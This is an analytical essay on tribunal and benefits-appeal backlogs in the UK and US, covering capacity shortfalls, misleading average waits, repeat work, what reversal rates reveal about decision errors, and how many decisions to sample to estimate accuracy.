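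The last column shows why such waits persist after receipts return to normal. Only spare capacity reduces a backlog, and a team at 95% utilisation has just 5% of its time to spare. That team could take years to clear the backlog from a single bad quarter, even though a finance ministry may regard it as efficient.

### The capacity UK tribunals lacked

A tribunal's backlog stays level when it disposes of as many appeals as it receives. If it receives more, the proportional increase in capacity it needs is appeals received divided by appeals disposed of, minus one. Rizzotti and Tomlinson calculated this for three British jurisdictions over the four financial years from 2021–22 to 2024–25. The immigration and asylum tribunal received 214,637 appeals and disposed of 159,207, so it would have needed 34.8% more capacity to keep its backlog at its early 2021 level. That would have required about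 5,000 more sitting days a year, or 3.54 disposals per sitting day instead of 2.63.

The calculation assumes that the extra sitting days would have been as productive as the existing ones. Disposals per sitting day had already fallen to about half their early-2010s level in social security and immigration, possibly because reforms removed simpler cases and left harder ones. They have been roughly flat since 2018–19, so a drop in productivity can't have started the backlog's recent growth.

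The shortfall in social security may be smaller than the 12.7% that Rizzotti and Tomlinson found. In September 2026, two months after they published, the Ministry raised its figures for social security disposals from April 2023 onwards to include cases from the Cardiff region that it had missed.

The lower half of the table makes the same calculation with the Ministry's figures for April to June 2026.

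| | Social security | Immigration and asylum | Special educational needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts, 2021–22 to 2024–25 | 502,138 | 214,637 | 64,874 |
| Disposals, same period | 445,639 | 159,207 | 53,824 |
| Extra capacity needed to keep the backlog level | 12.7% | 34.8% | 20.5% |
| Receipts, April–June 2026 | 46,000 | 22,000 | 8,800 |
| Disposals, same quarter | 31,000 | 17,000 | 6,900 |
| Extra capacity needed to keep the backlog level | 48% | 29% | 28% |
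| Backlog, end of June 2026 | 129,000 | 156,000 | 18,000 |

Social security went from the smallest shortfall to the largest in little more than a year. Its backlog rose by about 50,000 in the year to June 2026, nearly as much as in the previous four financial years combined. One quarter may be unrepresentative, and the Ministry thinks it may be overcounting open cases by about 5,000, but neither problem is large enough to explain the change.

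Stopping the growth would not shorten the queue. If the immigration tribunal raised its disposals to 22,000 a quarter, its 156,000 open cases would still represent 92 weeks of work, and everyone who appealed would face roughly that wait for as long as the balance held. To bring the backlog down to a target N* over T periods, disposals have to reach

$$D = A + \frac{N - N^*}{T}$$

To halve the immigration backlog in three years, the tribunal would have to clear 6,500 old cases a quarter on top of 22,000 new ones. The total of 28,500 is 68% more than it cleared in the latest quarter. After three years, it would need to clear only the 22,000 new cases each quarter, leaving about 23% of the enlarged capacity surplus.

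Governments are reluctant to recruit permanent judges for a temporary job. British tribunals partly solve this by using fee-paid judges, who work by the session and did 62% of tribunal sittings in 2025–26 (excluding the immigration chamber). But the social security tribunal held 3% fewer sittings that year than the year before, even as its backlog grew, while the immigration tribunal sat on 3% more days.

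### Waits measured on finished cases

Immigration and asylum appeals that ended in April to June 2026 had taken 65 weeks on average, but clearing the existing backlog at that quarter's rate of disposals would take 119 weeks. For social security appeals, the published average was 37 weeks, and clearing the backlog would take 54.

The two figures differ mainly because they describe different people. Someone whose appeal ended in May 2026 after 65 weeks had joined the queue early in 2025, when it was much shorter. By June 2025 it held about 105,000 cases, and a year later it held 156,000. A person who joins now has all 156,000 ahead of them, and the tribunal would take 119 weeks to clear those at its current pace. This is a projection, since the tribunal may speed up. But 65 weeks is not a good forecast either, and Rizzotti and Tomlinson warn that waits may rise further as the tribunal decides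 the cases now in the queue.

The published average also includes people who never got a decision. Judges decided only 45% of the immigration appeals that ended that quarter. Appellants withdrew 29%, the tribunal struck out 17% because nobody had paid the fee, and the other 9% were invalid or late. Many of the appeals that ended without a decision probably did so well before a hearing, so people who need a judge are likely to wait longer than the published average.

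American figures have the same limitation. The Social Security Administration's *Average Wait Time Until Hearing Held Report* (2026) includes a note that its averages apply only to cases closed in that month. In July 2026, the agency's *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (2026) listed "historic lows in hearings wait times" among the past year's achievements. The cases the agency closed in the first ten months of the fiscal year had taken 267 days on average, down from 285 the year before, but the number of people waiting had risen by 30% since October.

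Between October and July, the share of open cases pending for more than 180 days rose from 30% to 38%, while the share pending for more than a year fell from 5.6% to 4.2%. The offices were clearing their oldest cases, but a growing share of the rest had been waiting more than 180 days.

Average waits can mislead in the opposite direction too. A tribunal that clears its oldest cases first will report a longer average wait while it does so, because those cases enter the statistics only when they are finished. A manager judged on that average has a reason to finish new, easy cases instead.

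### How clearing one queue fills the next

In a system with several stages, a case closed at one stage can become a new case at the next. The Home Office began deciding asylum claims faster in 2023, which moved part of its backlog to the tribunal. The number of new appeals has started to fall, as Rizzotti and Tomlinson expected, but the backlog there is still growing because the tribunal closes fewer cases than it receives.

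Social Security has gone through a similar sequence on a larger scale. Pending initial disability claims fell from 1.27 million in June 2024 to about 830,000 in early 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026).

The Social Security Administration expected this work to move on to reconsideration and then to hearings. Its budget request to Congress, *Limitation on Administrative Expenses*, forecast that from fiscal 2025 to fiscal 2026, completed reconsiderations would rise from 605,000 to 712,000, requests for hearings from 414,000 to 495,000, and pending hearings from 281,000 to 349,000. Pending hearings passed 349,000 in March, six months early.

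The initial queue has also begun to grow again. NTD's *Social Security Cuts Phone Wait Times From 42 Minutes to 7 Minutes* (2026) reports 853,000 pending in May, and *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) reports 911,000 at the end of the fiscal year. The agency correctly described this as a 23% fall from nearly 1.2 million two years earlier, but it had forecast 815,000. It had ended fiscal 2025 with 885,000 pending, so the backlog rose by 26,000 over the year, provided the agency counted the same way throughout.

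Hearing requests fell from about 2,400 per working day in December to 1,740 in July. Fewer decisions coming through from the earlier stages would explain the drop, though changes at reconsideration could too.

The total time across all stages is what matters to claimants. Faster initial decisions help everyone who wins at the first attempt, and those who lose find out sooner. But an agency that reports each queue separately can announce record performance at one stage while some of the same people wait at another.

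### Staff cuts at Social Security

The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank critical of the agency, instead links the hearings backlog to staff losses. It counted a rise of more than 73,000 pending cases between January 2025 and February 2026. It also objects that the agency now publishes fewer performance figures (CBPP, 2026).

The Social Security Administration's workforce fell from 57,998 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2024 to 54,063 in 2025, with 51,205 estimated for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration (SSA) Staffing Levels* (2026). Staffing in the part of the agency that handles disability appeals fell by only about 2% in a single year, after adjusting for a reorganisation. The agency's budget tables show a drop from 8,845 to 6,764, but most of that is because the agency moved quality staff into a new unit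 with 1,865 posts in fiscal 2026.

The hearing offices disposed of more cases even as they lost judges, which suggests that the loss of judges did not cause most of the backlog. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the number of judges on duty fell from 990 to 922, and the number available to hear cases fell from about 916 to 845. Disposals rose because each available judge's output increased from 1.56 decisions a day to 2.06. A government shutdown made October unusually slow, but judges were also deciding more cases in July than in December.

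Over the first ten months of fiscal 2026, disposals per working day were about 6% higher than in fiscal 2025, and receipts per working day were about 25% higher. The increase in receipts accounts for most of the growth in the queue.

If the offices had kept as many available judges as they had in October, and each had decided cases at the average rate for the period, they would have finished about 16,000 more cases by July. Pending cases rose by nearly 84,000, so keeping the judges would have prevented about a fifth of the increase. This rough estimate leaves out judges lost before October, but pending cases rose by only about 8,000 between January and September 2025, then by 65,000 in the next five months as hearing requests surged, according to the think tank's count and the agency's monthly figures.

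Staffing is therefore the smaller cause, though it may matter more in future. Hearing office staff worked 79,000 hours of overtime in July 2026, equal to about 400 extra full-time employees, compared with 8,400 hours in October. The agency plans a further 21% rise in hearing productivity in fiscal 2027, helped by software that drafts decisions and schedules hearings. If productivity rises less than planned, the agency will have fewer judges to make up the difference.

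### Cases that come back

So far each disposal has removed one case for good. In practice some cases return, because a panel adjourns the hearing, a higher body finds a mistake or the appellant tries again with new evidence. If a share r of finished cases comes back each time, the total number of cases to handle is

$$A + rA + r^2A + \dots = \frac{A}{1 - r}$$

If r, the share of reviewed appeals that come back, is 10%, every 100 appeals lead to about 111 reviews. If r is 50%, they lead to 200. The hypothetical agency began with 9,000 hours of incoming work and 10,000 hours of review time. If one in ten of its reviewed appeals came back and took as long as before, the work would rise to 10,000 hours and utilisation to 100%.

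Adjourned hearings are the most common kind of repeat work in British tribunals. The panel and the parties are ready for the hearing, but something is missing, such as a medical report, so the panel has to set another date. The tribunal usually can't use the lost time for another case. The social security tribunal adjourned 17,000 hearings in 2025–26, or 21% of those it had listed. If a relisted hearing is just as likely to be adjourned as the first, each case needs 1.27 hearings on average.

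In the early 2010s, the tribunal adjourned between 10% and 15% of its hearings. If the rate returned to 10%, each case would need only 1.11 hearings on average, and the same sitting days would complete about 14% more cases. That is slightly more than the 12.7% shortfall in social security between 2021 and 2025. The 14% is optimistic because an adjourned hearing may take less time than a full one, and some adjournments protect appellants who would otherwise lose because a document was missing. Even so, chasing medical reports before the hearing is probably cheaper than appointing judges.

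The figures for immigration are much less reliable. Rizzotti and Tomlinson report that one in four immigration hearings was adjourned in 2024–25, but the Ministry of Justice cautions that its data for that year cover only 10% of cases. In special educational needs, the tribunal adjourned 7% of hearings in 2025–26 but postponed 78%. It sets a hearing date as soon as an appeal arrives, without asking whether the parties can attend. A postponement does less damage than an adjournment, because staff can often give the slot to another case.

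An appeals reform can generate a great deal of repeat work. American veterans have had three lanes for appeals since 2019, and the clearest example is the lane for supplemental claims, which bring new evidence. According to Hennings (2026), in *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, the number of these claims nearly tripled from 236,808 in fiscal 2020, the first full year, to 685,669 in fiscal 2025.

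Cases also move between lanes. If a higher-level reviewer finds that the department failed in its duty to help gather evidence, the department opens a new supplemental claim. Since the reform, a case that the Board of Veterans' Appeals remands also goes to the supplemental lane. The Board's involvement then ends and it records the case as disposed of, even though the veteran still has no final answer. A veteran who disagrees with the new decision has to file another appeal.

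The department doesn't publish how many supplemental claims begin in this way. The Board issued 71,262 decisions under the new system in fiscal 2024. In fiscal 2025, it remanded all or part of 39% of such decisions. At that rate, about 28,000 of the 2024 decisions would have gone back, equal to about 5% of the 539,063 supplemental claims in fiscal 2024. Remands from the Board therefore can't explain most of the growth.

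A better explanation is the PACT Act of 2022, which extended benefits to many more veterans exposed to toxic substances. People the department had already refused could apply again under the new rules. Reviewing the same veteran's condition a second time is repeat work, but it does not mean that the first decision was wrong at the time.

Hennings puts more weight on the rule that keeps lawyers out until the department has made its first decision, which leaves veterans to gather much of their evidence after a refusal. In fiscal 2025, 48% of supplemental claims succeeded at least in part. The argument is plausible, although Hennings is a partner in a law firm that represents veterans and would gain if lawyers could get involved earlier. No public figures compare veterans who had lawyers with those who didn't.

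Repeat work also makes reported waits look shorter than they are. The department aims to finish each supplemental claim and each higher-level review within 125 days, and it met that target for 98% of higher-level reviews in fiscal 2025. But if a review takes 120 days and leads to a supplemental claim that takes another 120, the veteran waits 240 days even though the department met its target both times. The department's inspector general has recommended that it publish the combined time.

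### Whether shorter waits attract more appeals

When an agency shortens its queue by adding reviewers and reducing repeat work, the queue may fill up again. George Priest, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Private Litigants and the Court Congestion Problem* (1989) that this tends to happen in civil courts, where most disputes settle. A long wait for trial makes settlement more attractive. When a court adds judges and the wait falls, some people who would have settled now prefer a trial, and their cases lengthen the queue until the wait is again long enough to deter others. Similarly, when a city widens a busy road, drivers who had been avoiding it come back.

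This argument fits the condition for appealing, q × B > C. Delay adds to C, and it also lowers B for anyone who needs the money now. A shorter wait should therefore prompt appeals from people who had thought appealing wasn't worth the trouble.

But unlike Priest's litigants, refused benefit claimants rarely get a settlement offer. Their alternative to appealing is usually to give up or apply again, and someone with no other income may appeal however long it takes. In asylum, a shorter queue might even discourage some appeals. An appellant can usually stay in the country until the case ends, so a person with a weak case benefits from a long wait.

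Social Security's recent experience gives Priest only limited support. The Social Security Administration's *FY 2027 President's Budget* reports that hearing waits fell by nearly 60 days between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025. Requests for hearings then jumped in fiscal 2026, but the agency had predicted most of that jump from the number of reconsiderations it planned to complete. It expected about 70 hearing requests for every 100 completed reconsiderations, almost the same ratio as the year before. At the pace of the first ten months, requests would have reached roughly 519,000 for the year, about 5% more than the forecast of 495,000. Shorter waits may explain some of that 5%, but little else.

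Recent figures for British social security appeals run counter to the theory's prediction. The average wait rose from 34 to 37 weeks in the year to June 2026, yet the number of new appeals rose by 55%. Longer waits may have put some people off, but other causes of appeals were clearly much stronger. The tribunal's earlier history is inconclusive. Its backlog fell from 125,000 in early 2018 to 32,000 in 2021, and new appeals then increased, as Priest would predict, but the pandemic had reduced them and they would have recovered anyway.

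A better test would compare hearing offices. Social Security reports average waits for each office, and most claimants don't choose theirs. If the agency sent extra judges to only some offices, researchers could see whether a larger share of people denied benefits in those areas then asked for a hearing.

The answer affects how far extra capacity will reduce waits. Suppose the number of appeals falls by ε% whenever the wait rises by 1%, and the queue settles where receipts equal disposals. If capacity grows by a factor g, the new wait is the old one multiplied by

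$$g^{-1/\varepsilon}$$

With 20% more capacity, the wait falls by 60% if ε is 0.2, by 17% if it is 1 and by 9% if it is 2. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because the model leaves out everything else that affects how many appeals are filed. In all three cases the tribunal eventually decides 20% more appeals, and the extra appeals come from people the old wait had deterred. Whether that is good or bad depends on how many of those people were right to appeal.

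## What a reversal rate says about errors

An agency's reversal rate, the share of appellants who win, is the obvious measure of how many were right. Critics often quote it as proof of bad decisions, and the rates in the large British and American systems look alarming.

| System and period | Appellants who won | What counts as a win | What the rate leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special educational needs, England, 2024–25 | 99.2% | A decision for the family or a concession by the council, even a partial one | Withdrawn appeals |
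| Personal independence payment, 2025–26 | 65% (76% in 2019–20) | A tribunal hearing that changes the decision in the claimant's favour | Concessions before the hearing, withdrawals |
| UK asylum, 2025 | 40% | A judge allows the appeal | Appeals that were withdrawn, unpaid, invalid or late |
| US Social Security disability hearings, year to July 2026 | 57.6% | A full or partial award of benefits | Dismissed requests |

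The three British rates come from Rizzotti and Tomlinson, and the American one from Chronicle Legal's *ALJ Statistics Trends*, which uses the Social Security Administration's public files. The rates differ partly because they are counted differently. A family that wanted a place at a particular school and got only a few extra hours of support can still count as a winner. American judges made 204,649 awards in 355,317 decisions, but the hearing offices also closed about 70,000 other requests, for reasons such as a missed hearing. If those are included, the success rate falls to 48%. In the UK's immigration tribunal, judges allowed 38% of the appeals they decided in April to June 2026, but those allowed appeals were only 17% of all the appeals that ended in that period.

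### One rate, many possible error rates

Suppose an agency refuses 1,000,000 applications and 10% of the refusals are wrong. People appeal 20% of the wrong refusals and 2% of the correct ones, and the reviewers always reach the right answer. The agency then improves its decisions so that only 2% of refusals are wrong. It also explains its decisions better, so people appeal 40% of the wrong refusals and 0.5% of the correct ones.

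| | Original system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 18,000 | 4,900 |
| All appeals | 38,000 | 12,900 |
| Reversal rate | 53% | 62% |
| Wrong refusals that nobody contests | 80,000 | 12,000 |

The improved system makes a fifth as many mistakes but has a higher reversal rate, so anyone comparing the two agencies by that rate would pick the wrong one. The original system's rate also leaves out the 80,000 people who were wrongly refused and did not appeal.

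If V is the reversal rate, e the share of refusals that are wrong, and a_w and a_c the appeal rates for wrong and correct refusals, then

$$\frac{V}{1-V} = \frac{e}{1-e} \times \frac{a_w}{a_c}$$

An agency knows its reversal rate, V, but it can't work out e, the share of refusals that are wrong, without knowing how much more likely people are to appeal a wrong refusal than a correct one. If V is 65% and people are twice as likely to appeal a wrong refusal, 48% of refusals are wrong. If they are ten times as likely, 16% are wrong, and if they are fifty times as likely, under 4% are wrong.

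Tribunals can overturn a large share of the decisions they hear but a small share of all decisions. In *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tracks 3.6 million initial decisions on personal independence payment (PIP), made after an assessment between 2021 and 2025, through to any appeal. Tribunals overturned 65% of the decisions they heard but only 3% of all the decisions, because claimants had appealed just 7%. There was a similar gap between the two rates in George Eldridge's case.

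The 3% is no better as an error rate, because it leaves out the decisions that DWP changed itself, at reconsideration or after the claimant had appealed. Including those, DWP or a tribunal changed roughly 7% of the 3.6 million decisions, though a few may be counted twice. If every change corrected a mistake, the error rate was at least about 7%. The figures set no useful upper limit, because nobody knows how many uncontested decisions were wrong.

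### Reversals without a mistake

Not every changed decision corrects a mistake that the first official could have avoided, because the reviewer often has more evidence, such as new medical records or an expert's testimony. In 2019, DWP began contacting PIP claimants during reconsideration to collect further evidence. The share of reconsiderations that changed the award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. Since the original decisions are unlikely to have become so much worse in a year, many were probably reasonable given the limited evidence on file, even though the claimants were entitled to the money all along.

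The claimant's condition may also have worsened. DisabilitySecrets' *What Are My Chances of Winning a Social Security Disability Appeal?* gives this as one reason why American judges approve more claims than the state offices do. After waiting many months, some applicants are sicker than when they applied. They are also older, and the rules make it easier to qualify from 50 and again from 55. This explains less in British benefit appeals, because the tribunal must judge the claimant's situation as it was on the date of the decision. But asylum judges assess the danger at the time of the hearing, so a coup or a ceasefire can change the outcome of a case that the caseworker decided correctly.

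Meeting the person can matter as much as new documents. A file may record that someone can walk 200 metres without mentioning that they then have to lie down for an hour. A judge or doctor can ask about this at a hearing. Many American claimants also have a lawyer or other representative by then. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit office, found in *Social Security Disability* (2017) that claimants with representatives won nearly three times as often as those without. That comparison probably overstates how much representatives help, since most are paid only if they win and so have good reason to turn down weak cases.

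Some reviewers apply a different legal test from the first official's. A tribunal that decides the facts afresh can replace any decision it disagrees with, but a court that hears only points of law must leave many doubtful findings in place. About three-quarters of appeals in American courts fail, according to Shavell's *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (2010). Yet the veterans' court sends back most of the cases it decides, often because the Board explained its decision badly. The question at issue also affects the result, even within one tribunal. In April to June 2026, British claimants won 67% of PIP hearings but 45% of those about Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*.

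Concessions can raise or lower the reversal rate, depending on whether the statistics include them. If 60 of 100 appellants have good cases and the agency concedes 30 of those before the hearing, the tribunal hears the other 70 appeals and allows 30. Its reversal rate is then 43% instead of 60%. DWP conceded 19% of the PIP appeals in its five-year figures. Counting these concessions as the special needs statistics do would raise the success rate from 65% to about 73%.

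PIP claimants now win less often at tribunal hearings than they did in 2019–20. DWP conceded 37% of appeals against decisions made in 2020–21 but only 17% of those against decisions made in 2024–25. Fewer concessions should have left more strong cases for the tribunal and raised the success rate at hearings, but the rate fell. Better initial decisions, weaker appeals or stricter panels could explain the fall, but the statistics can't separate these explanations.

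### Reviewers who disagree

A reversal may also mean only that two people saw the same case differently. The best-known evidence comes from American asylum claims. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, examined decisions at every level from the first interview to the federal appeals courts. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another. An applicant's chances also depended strongly on having legal representation and on the judge's gender and previous career. The paper proposed better training and a more independent appeals body rather than quotas.

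If a clerk assigns cases at random and each judge hears enough of them, every judge in a court gets much the same mix, as the research organisation TRAC explained a decade later in *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*. Large gaps between judges in the same court must then come mostly from the judges, not from differences in their cases. In *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned*, TRAC found that the chance of asylum in San Francisco and Newark ranged from 3% to 90% depending on the judge. In New York, the most generous judge refused 3% of applicants and the strictest refused 58.5%.

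GAO made a more careful comparison for disability hearings. It analysed 3.3 million decisions from 2007 to 2015, using a statistical model to hold constant the claimant's age and impairment, the hearing office, local unemployment and many other factors. It then estimated how a claim that was average on all these factors would fare with different judges. A strict judge (at the 5th percentile) would allow it 42% of the time, and a generous one (at the 95th percentile) 88%. For 2015 alone the gap was 45 points, which matches the range of 37% to 82% that FEDweek, a news service for federal employees, quoted from the audit.

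The data did not directly measure the severity of each person's impairment, so the model could not compare identical claims. But random assignment makes it unlikely that some judges consistently got sicker claimants. Social Security officials were not surprised by the result. Many of these cases depend on whether a person could do another job that exists in the national economy, and reasonable people can differ about that.

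If a judge who allows 37% of typical claims and another who allows 82% heard the same 100 claims, they would disagree on at least 45. At least one of them would be wrong each time, unless the law has no single right answer. Such differences probably persist. In the year to July 2026, 281 of the 1,000 judges with at least 50 decisions allowed fewer than half of their claims and 208 allowed more than 70%, according to Chronicle Legal's *Social Security Hearing System Dashboard*. These are raw rates, so they also reflect differences between regions.

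When reviewers make mistakes, a reversal rate is harder to interpret, even if it barely changes. If the reviewers in the original system above got 15% of appeals wrong in each direction, the reversal rate would fall only from 53% to 52%, but they would confirm 3,000 wrong refusals and overturn 2,700 correct ones.

### Shavell on why appeals are cheap

Appeals can still help correct errors. People who lose usually know something about whether the decision was wrong, and Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argued that an appeals system makes use of this knowledge. If people with good grounds appeal more often than others, reviewers see a small set of cases with a high share of mistakes. Reviewing those cases may cost less than making every first decision more carefully.

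In the original system above, reviewers correct 20,000 errors in 38,000 appeals, or one for every 1.9 reviews. If they picked refusals at random, they would need ten reviews per correction. The advantage of reviewing appeals is larger in the improved system, where each correction takes 1.6 reviews, compared with 50 under random selection, because rarer errors are harder to find by chance.

Shavell's *Reply to a Comment* (1996) gives the condition under which only the wrongly treated appeal:

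$$R_c > c > R_n$$

Here R_c is the expected return from appealing when the decision was wrong, R_n the return when it was right, and c the private cost of an appeal. Suppose a benefit is worth $10,000, and a wrongly refused person would win an appeal 80% of the time and a rightly refused person 10%. The expected returns are $8,000 and $1,000, so if an appeal costs anything between those amounts, only wrongly refused people appeal. If a chatbot cuts the cost to $200, everyone appeals. In theory, the agency could then deter only the rightly refused with a $2,000 fee. Where an appeal costs more than even a wrongly refused person can expect to gain, the agency could offer a subsidy instead.

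People who have just lost their income can't pay a $2,000 fee, however good their case, so who appeals would depend on wealth as well as merit. The UK's immigration tribunal charges a far smaller fee, but there are no published figures on whether the appeals it strikes out for non-payment were weaker than the rest.

Schwartz, in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, challenged the assumption that appeal judges consider only the original case. If only people with good cases appealed, a judge could safely reverse every appealed decision without reading it, and then people with bad cases would appeal too. Shavell replied that it would be improper for a judge to cite the mere fact of an appeal as a reason to reverse. That is a reasonable answer about judges, but a published success rate of 99% could still encourage people with bad cases to appeal.

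Under the theory, nearly every appellant would win if the sorting were perfect and tribunals made no mistakes. Only the special needs tribunal comes close, and its rate includes partial wins. Asylum appeals succeed far less often, but this is compatible with the theory because being able to stay during the appeal raises R_n and brings weak cases forward.

Sorting by claimants can't fully explain the PIP reversals. DWP changed 16% of the decisions it reconsidered, which should have removed some of the clearest mistakes. About a quarter of the decisions it left unchanged were then changed, either at a tribunal or because DWP conceded the appeal. An outside panel that includes a doctor, holds a hearing and considers new evidence evidently finds things that a second official reading the file does not.

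The theory also works only if many people with good cases appeal. Very few American patients appeal denied insurance claims, so even a high success rate would correct only a small share of the errors.

Shavell later suggested a cheaper preliminary review for uncertain cases. In the 2010 article's illustration, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000. The preliminary review shows that an appeal has either a 90% or a 10% chance of success, and only those with a 90% chance go on to a full appeal. With these numbers, an appeal isn't worth any review if its initial chance is below about 23%. Between 23% and about 69%, it is better to start with the preliminary review. Above 69%, it is better to go straight to a full appeal, because the case would probably end up there anyway. Shavell would let appellants choose where to start,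 since they know most about their prospects. A benefit claimant without a lawyer is less likely to know this than a company with one.

### Priest and Klein on contested cases

George Priest, whose theory of court congestion appeared above, had already written about win rates with the economist Benjamin Klein. Their 1984 article argued that cases that go to trial are not a representative sample of all disputes. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, restate the argument and review the evidence gathered since. In the model, a dispute goes to trial only if

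$$P_p - P_d > \frac{C - S}{J}$$

where P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, C the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S their combined cost of settling, and J the sum at stake. If a trial would cost $30,000, a settlement $10,000 and the claim is worth $100,000, the estimates must differ by more than 20 percentage points.

Estimates differ enough to cause a trial mainly in close cases. Suppose the two sides judge the strength of the evidence slightly differently. If the case is near the legal borderline, the plaintiff may estimate a 50% chance of a plaintiff win and the defendant 16%, so they go to trial. In a hopeless case, the same difference might produce estimates of 2.2% and 0.1%, so they settle. As both sides get better at predicting, only the closest cases go to trial, and plaintiffs win about half of them whatever the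 legal standard. If one side has more to lose, it should win more than half.

The reversal rates in benefits and asylum don't cluster around 50%, and the prediction about stakes is no more accurate. An asylum seeker has far more to lose than the Home Office, so under this theory appellants should win most of their cases, but they win about 40%. These cases aren't an entirely fair test, because public agencies rarely bargain over a case as private litigants do. Klerman and Lee find only modest support for the 50% prediction even in ordinary litigation.

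The broader claim about selection has held up much better. In one of the studies they review, medical experts read the files of settled and tried malpractice claims. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the others, because defendants tended to settle the claims they deserved to lose. The tried cases therefore made doctors look more careful than they were. DWP's concessions could have a similar effect on PIP hearings.

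Selection can also work in the opposite direction. In thirteenth-century England, judges for a time ignored private settlements of criminal prosecutions and asked juries for verdicts anyway. Juries convicted 82% of defendants in the cases that had not settled and 37% in those that had. So an agency can't adjust its reversal rate for selection by subtracting a standard correction.

Priest and Klein's view that win rates could reveal nothing about the law or the people applying it now looks too pessimistic. Klerman and Lee showed in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014) that selection usually reduces the effect of a legal change on the win rate without eliminating it. Gelbach (2016) is more cautious about measuring legal change this way.

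### Wrong approvals

People who receive something they weren't entitled to don't appeal. An agency that approved every borderline application could, for example, avoid 80,000 wrong refusals but add 150,000 wrong approvals. Its error rate would rise while its appeals fell. An automated system tuned to keep complaints low could start making more of these wrong approvals without anyone noticing. The recipients may suffer if the agency finds the mistake years later and demands the money back.

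Appeals told the Social Security Administration little about which of its judges were wrongly approving claims. In fiscal 2016, the Appeals Council reviewed more than 154,000 of the judges' decisions and sent 13% back. But claimants rarely challenge a full award, so strict judges were reviewed far more than lenient ones. The agency did not review a random sample of awards until 2011. That year the press exposed a judge who had approved almost every claim and later went to prison for helping a lawyer fraudulently obtain benefits for thousands of people. Appeals were unlikely to catch him because those claimants had no reason to complain.

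### What the rate is good for

A reversal rate is more useful for comparing an agency with its own past than with other agencies. Suppose a software update in the original system above raises the share of refusals that are wrong from 10% to 15%. If appeal rates stay the same, the reversal rate rises from 53% to 64%. A rate of 64% means little on its own, since the improved system had a rate of 62%, but a rise of 11 points needs an explanation.

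Small changes may be chance. With n decided appeals in a month and a reversal rate V, the standard error of the rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{n}}$$

An agency that decides 250 appeals a month should expect its reversal rate to swing by up to about 9 percentage points from month to month, while one that decides 3,000 should start investigating at swings of about 2.5 points.

Even a large jump can have several causes, so it helps to track the number of successful appeals per 1,000 refusals alongside the rate.

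| Change to the original system | Appeals | Reversal rate | Successful appeals per 1,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,000 | 53% | 20 |
| 15% of refusals are wrong instead of 10% | 47,000 | 64% | 30 |
| People appeal twice as many correct refusals | 56,000 | 36% | 20 |
| People appeal 30% of wrong refusals instead of 20% | 48,000 | 63% | 30 |

If chatbots encourage weak appeals, the reversal rate falls sharply even though the decisions are no better. A steady number of successful appeals reveals this. But a new fault in the automated system and better legal advice produce almost identical appeal figures. The only way to distinguish them is to check refusals that nobody appealed, for example by reviewing a random sample.

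Changes in real reversal rates are often just as ambiguous. NOSSCR, an organisation of claimants' representatives, reported in *Daily Dose of Data from SSA* (2025) that the allowance rate at American disability hearings rose from 45% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. Chronicle Legal puts the fiscal 2024 rate at 58%, probably because it leaves out dismissals. NOSSCR suggested that more claimants were proving their cases, but more lenient judges or fewer dismissals would also raise the rate.

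Comparing types of decision within one agency can also point to problems. When claimants appeal DWP's reviews of existing PIP awards, DWP concedes 45% of the appeals, and tribunals overturn 80% of the decisions they hear. For initial decisions, the figures are 19% and 65%. Claimants appeal only 4% of the reviews, so most of these decisions may be sound, but DWP staff should still read a batch of them to see what goes wrong.

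The reversal rate is also slow to reveal faults. British social security appeals take about 37 weeks, so a fault introduced in January may not affect the rate until the autumn. Reconsiderations and concessions give an earlier warning. An agency that uses software should also group appeals by the date of the original decision and the version of the program that made it. If it groups them only by the date they finished, each month's figures will mix decisions from several versions, and a fault in one version will be much harder to see.

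## Sampling decisions to measure and correct errors

A random sample includes decisions that nobody appealed, which a reversal rate leaves out. If every decision has the same chance of selection, uncontested wrong refusals and wrong approvals will appear in the sample roughly as often as they occur overall, so the share of wrong decisions in the sample is an estimate of the error rate. The estimate also depends on how well reviewers identify errors, and at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals this was a bigger problem than the statistics.

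### How many decisions to check

The size of the sample depends mainly on how precise the estimate has to be:

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

Here n is the number of cases to check, p is the share of decisions expected to be correct, and e is the margin of error on either side of the estimate. The confidence level is set by z. When z is 1.96, about 95 out of 100 such samples will give an estimate within e of the true share of correct decisions.

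The Board assumes that 90% of its decisions are free of error and wants a monthly estimate within 5 percentage points. The formula gives 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 138 cases. The Board draws about 137 cases a month from its older "legacy" appeals and 164 from appeals under the system that began in 2019, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony to Congress on a GAO audit. The second sample is larger because the Board put the accuracy of those decisions at only 87.5%, and the required sample grows as accuracy falls towards 50%. Combining the monthly samples over a year narrows the margin to about 1.5 points.

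The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the margin of error, so an estimate within 1 percentage point instead of 5 takes 25 times as many cases, or about 3,460. The size of the caseload matters much less. For a caseload of N decisions, statisticians divide the initial sample size n by 1 + (n − 1)/N, which has little effect unless the sample is a large part of the caseload.

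| Decisions in the period | Sample for ±5 points | Sample for ±1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 136 | 2,570 |
| 1,000,000 | 138 | 3,450 |
| 10,000,000 | 138 | 3,460 |

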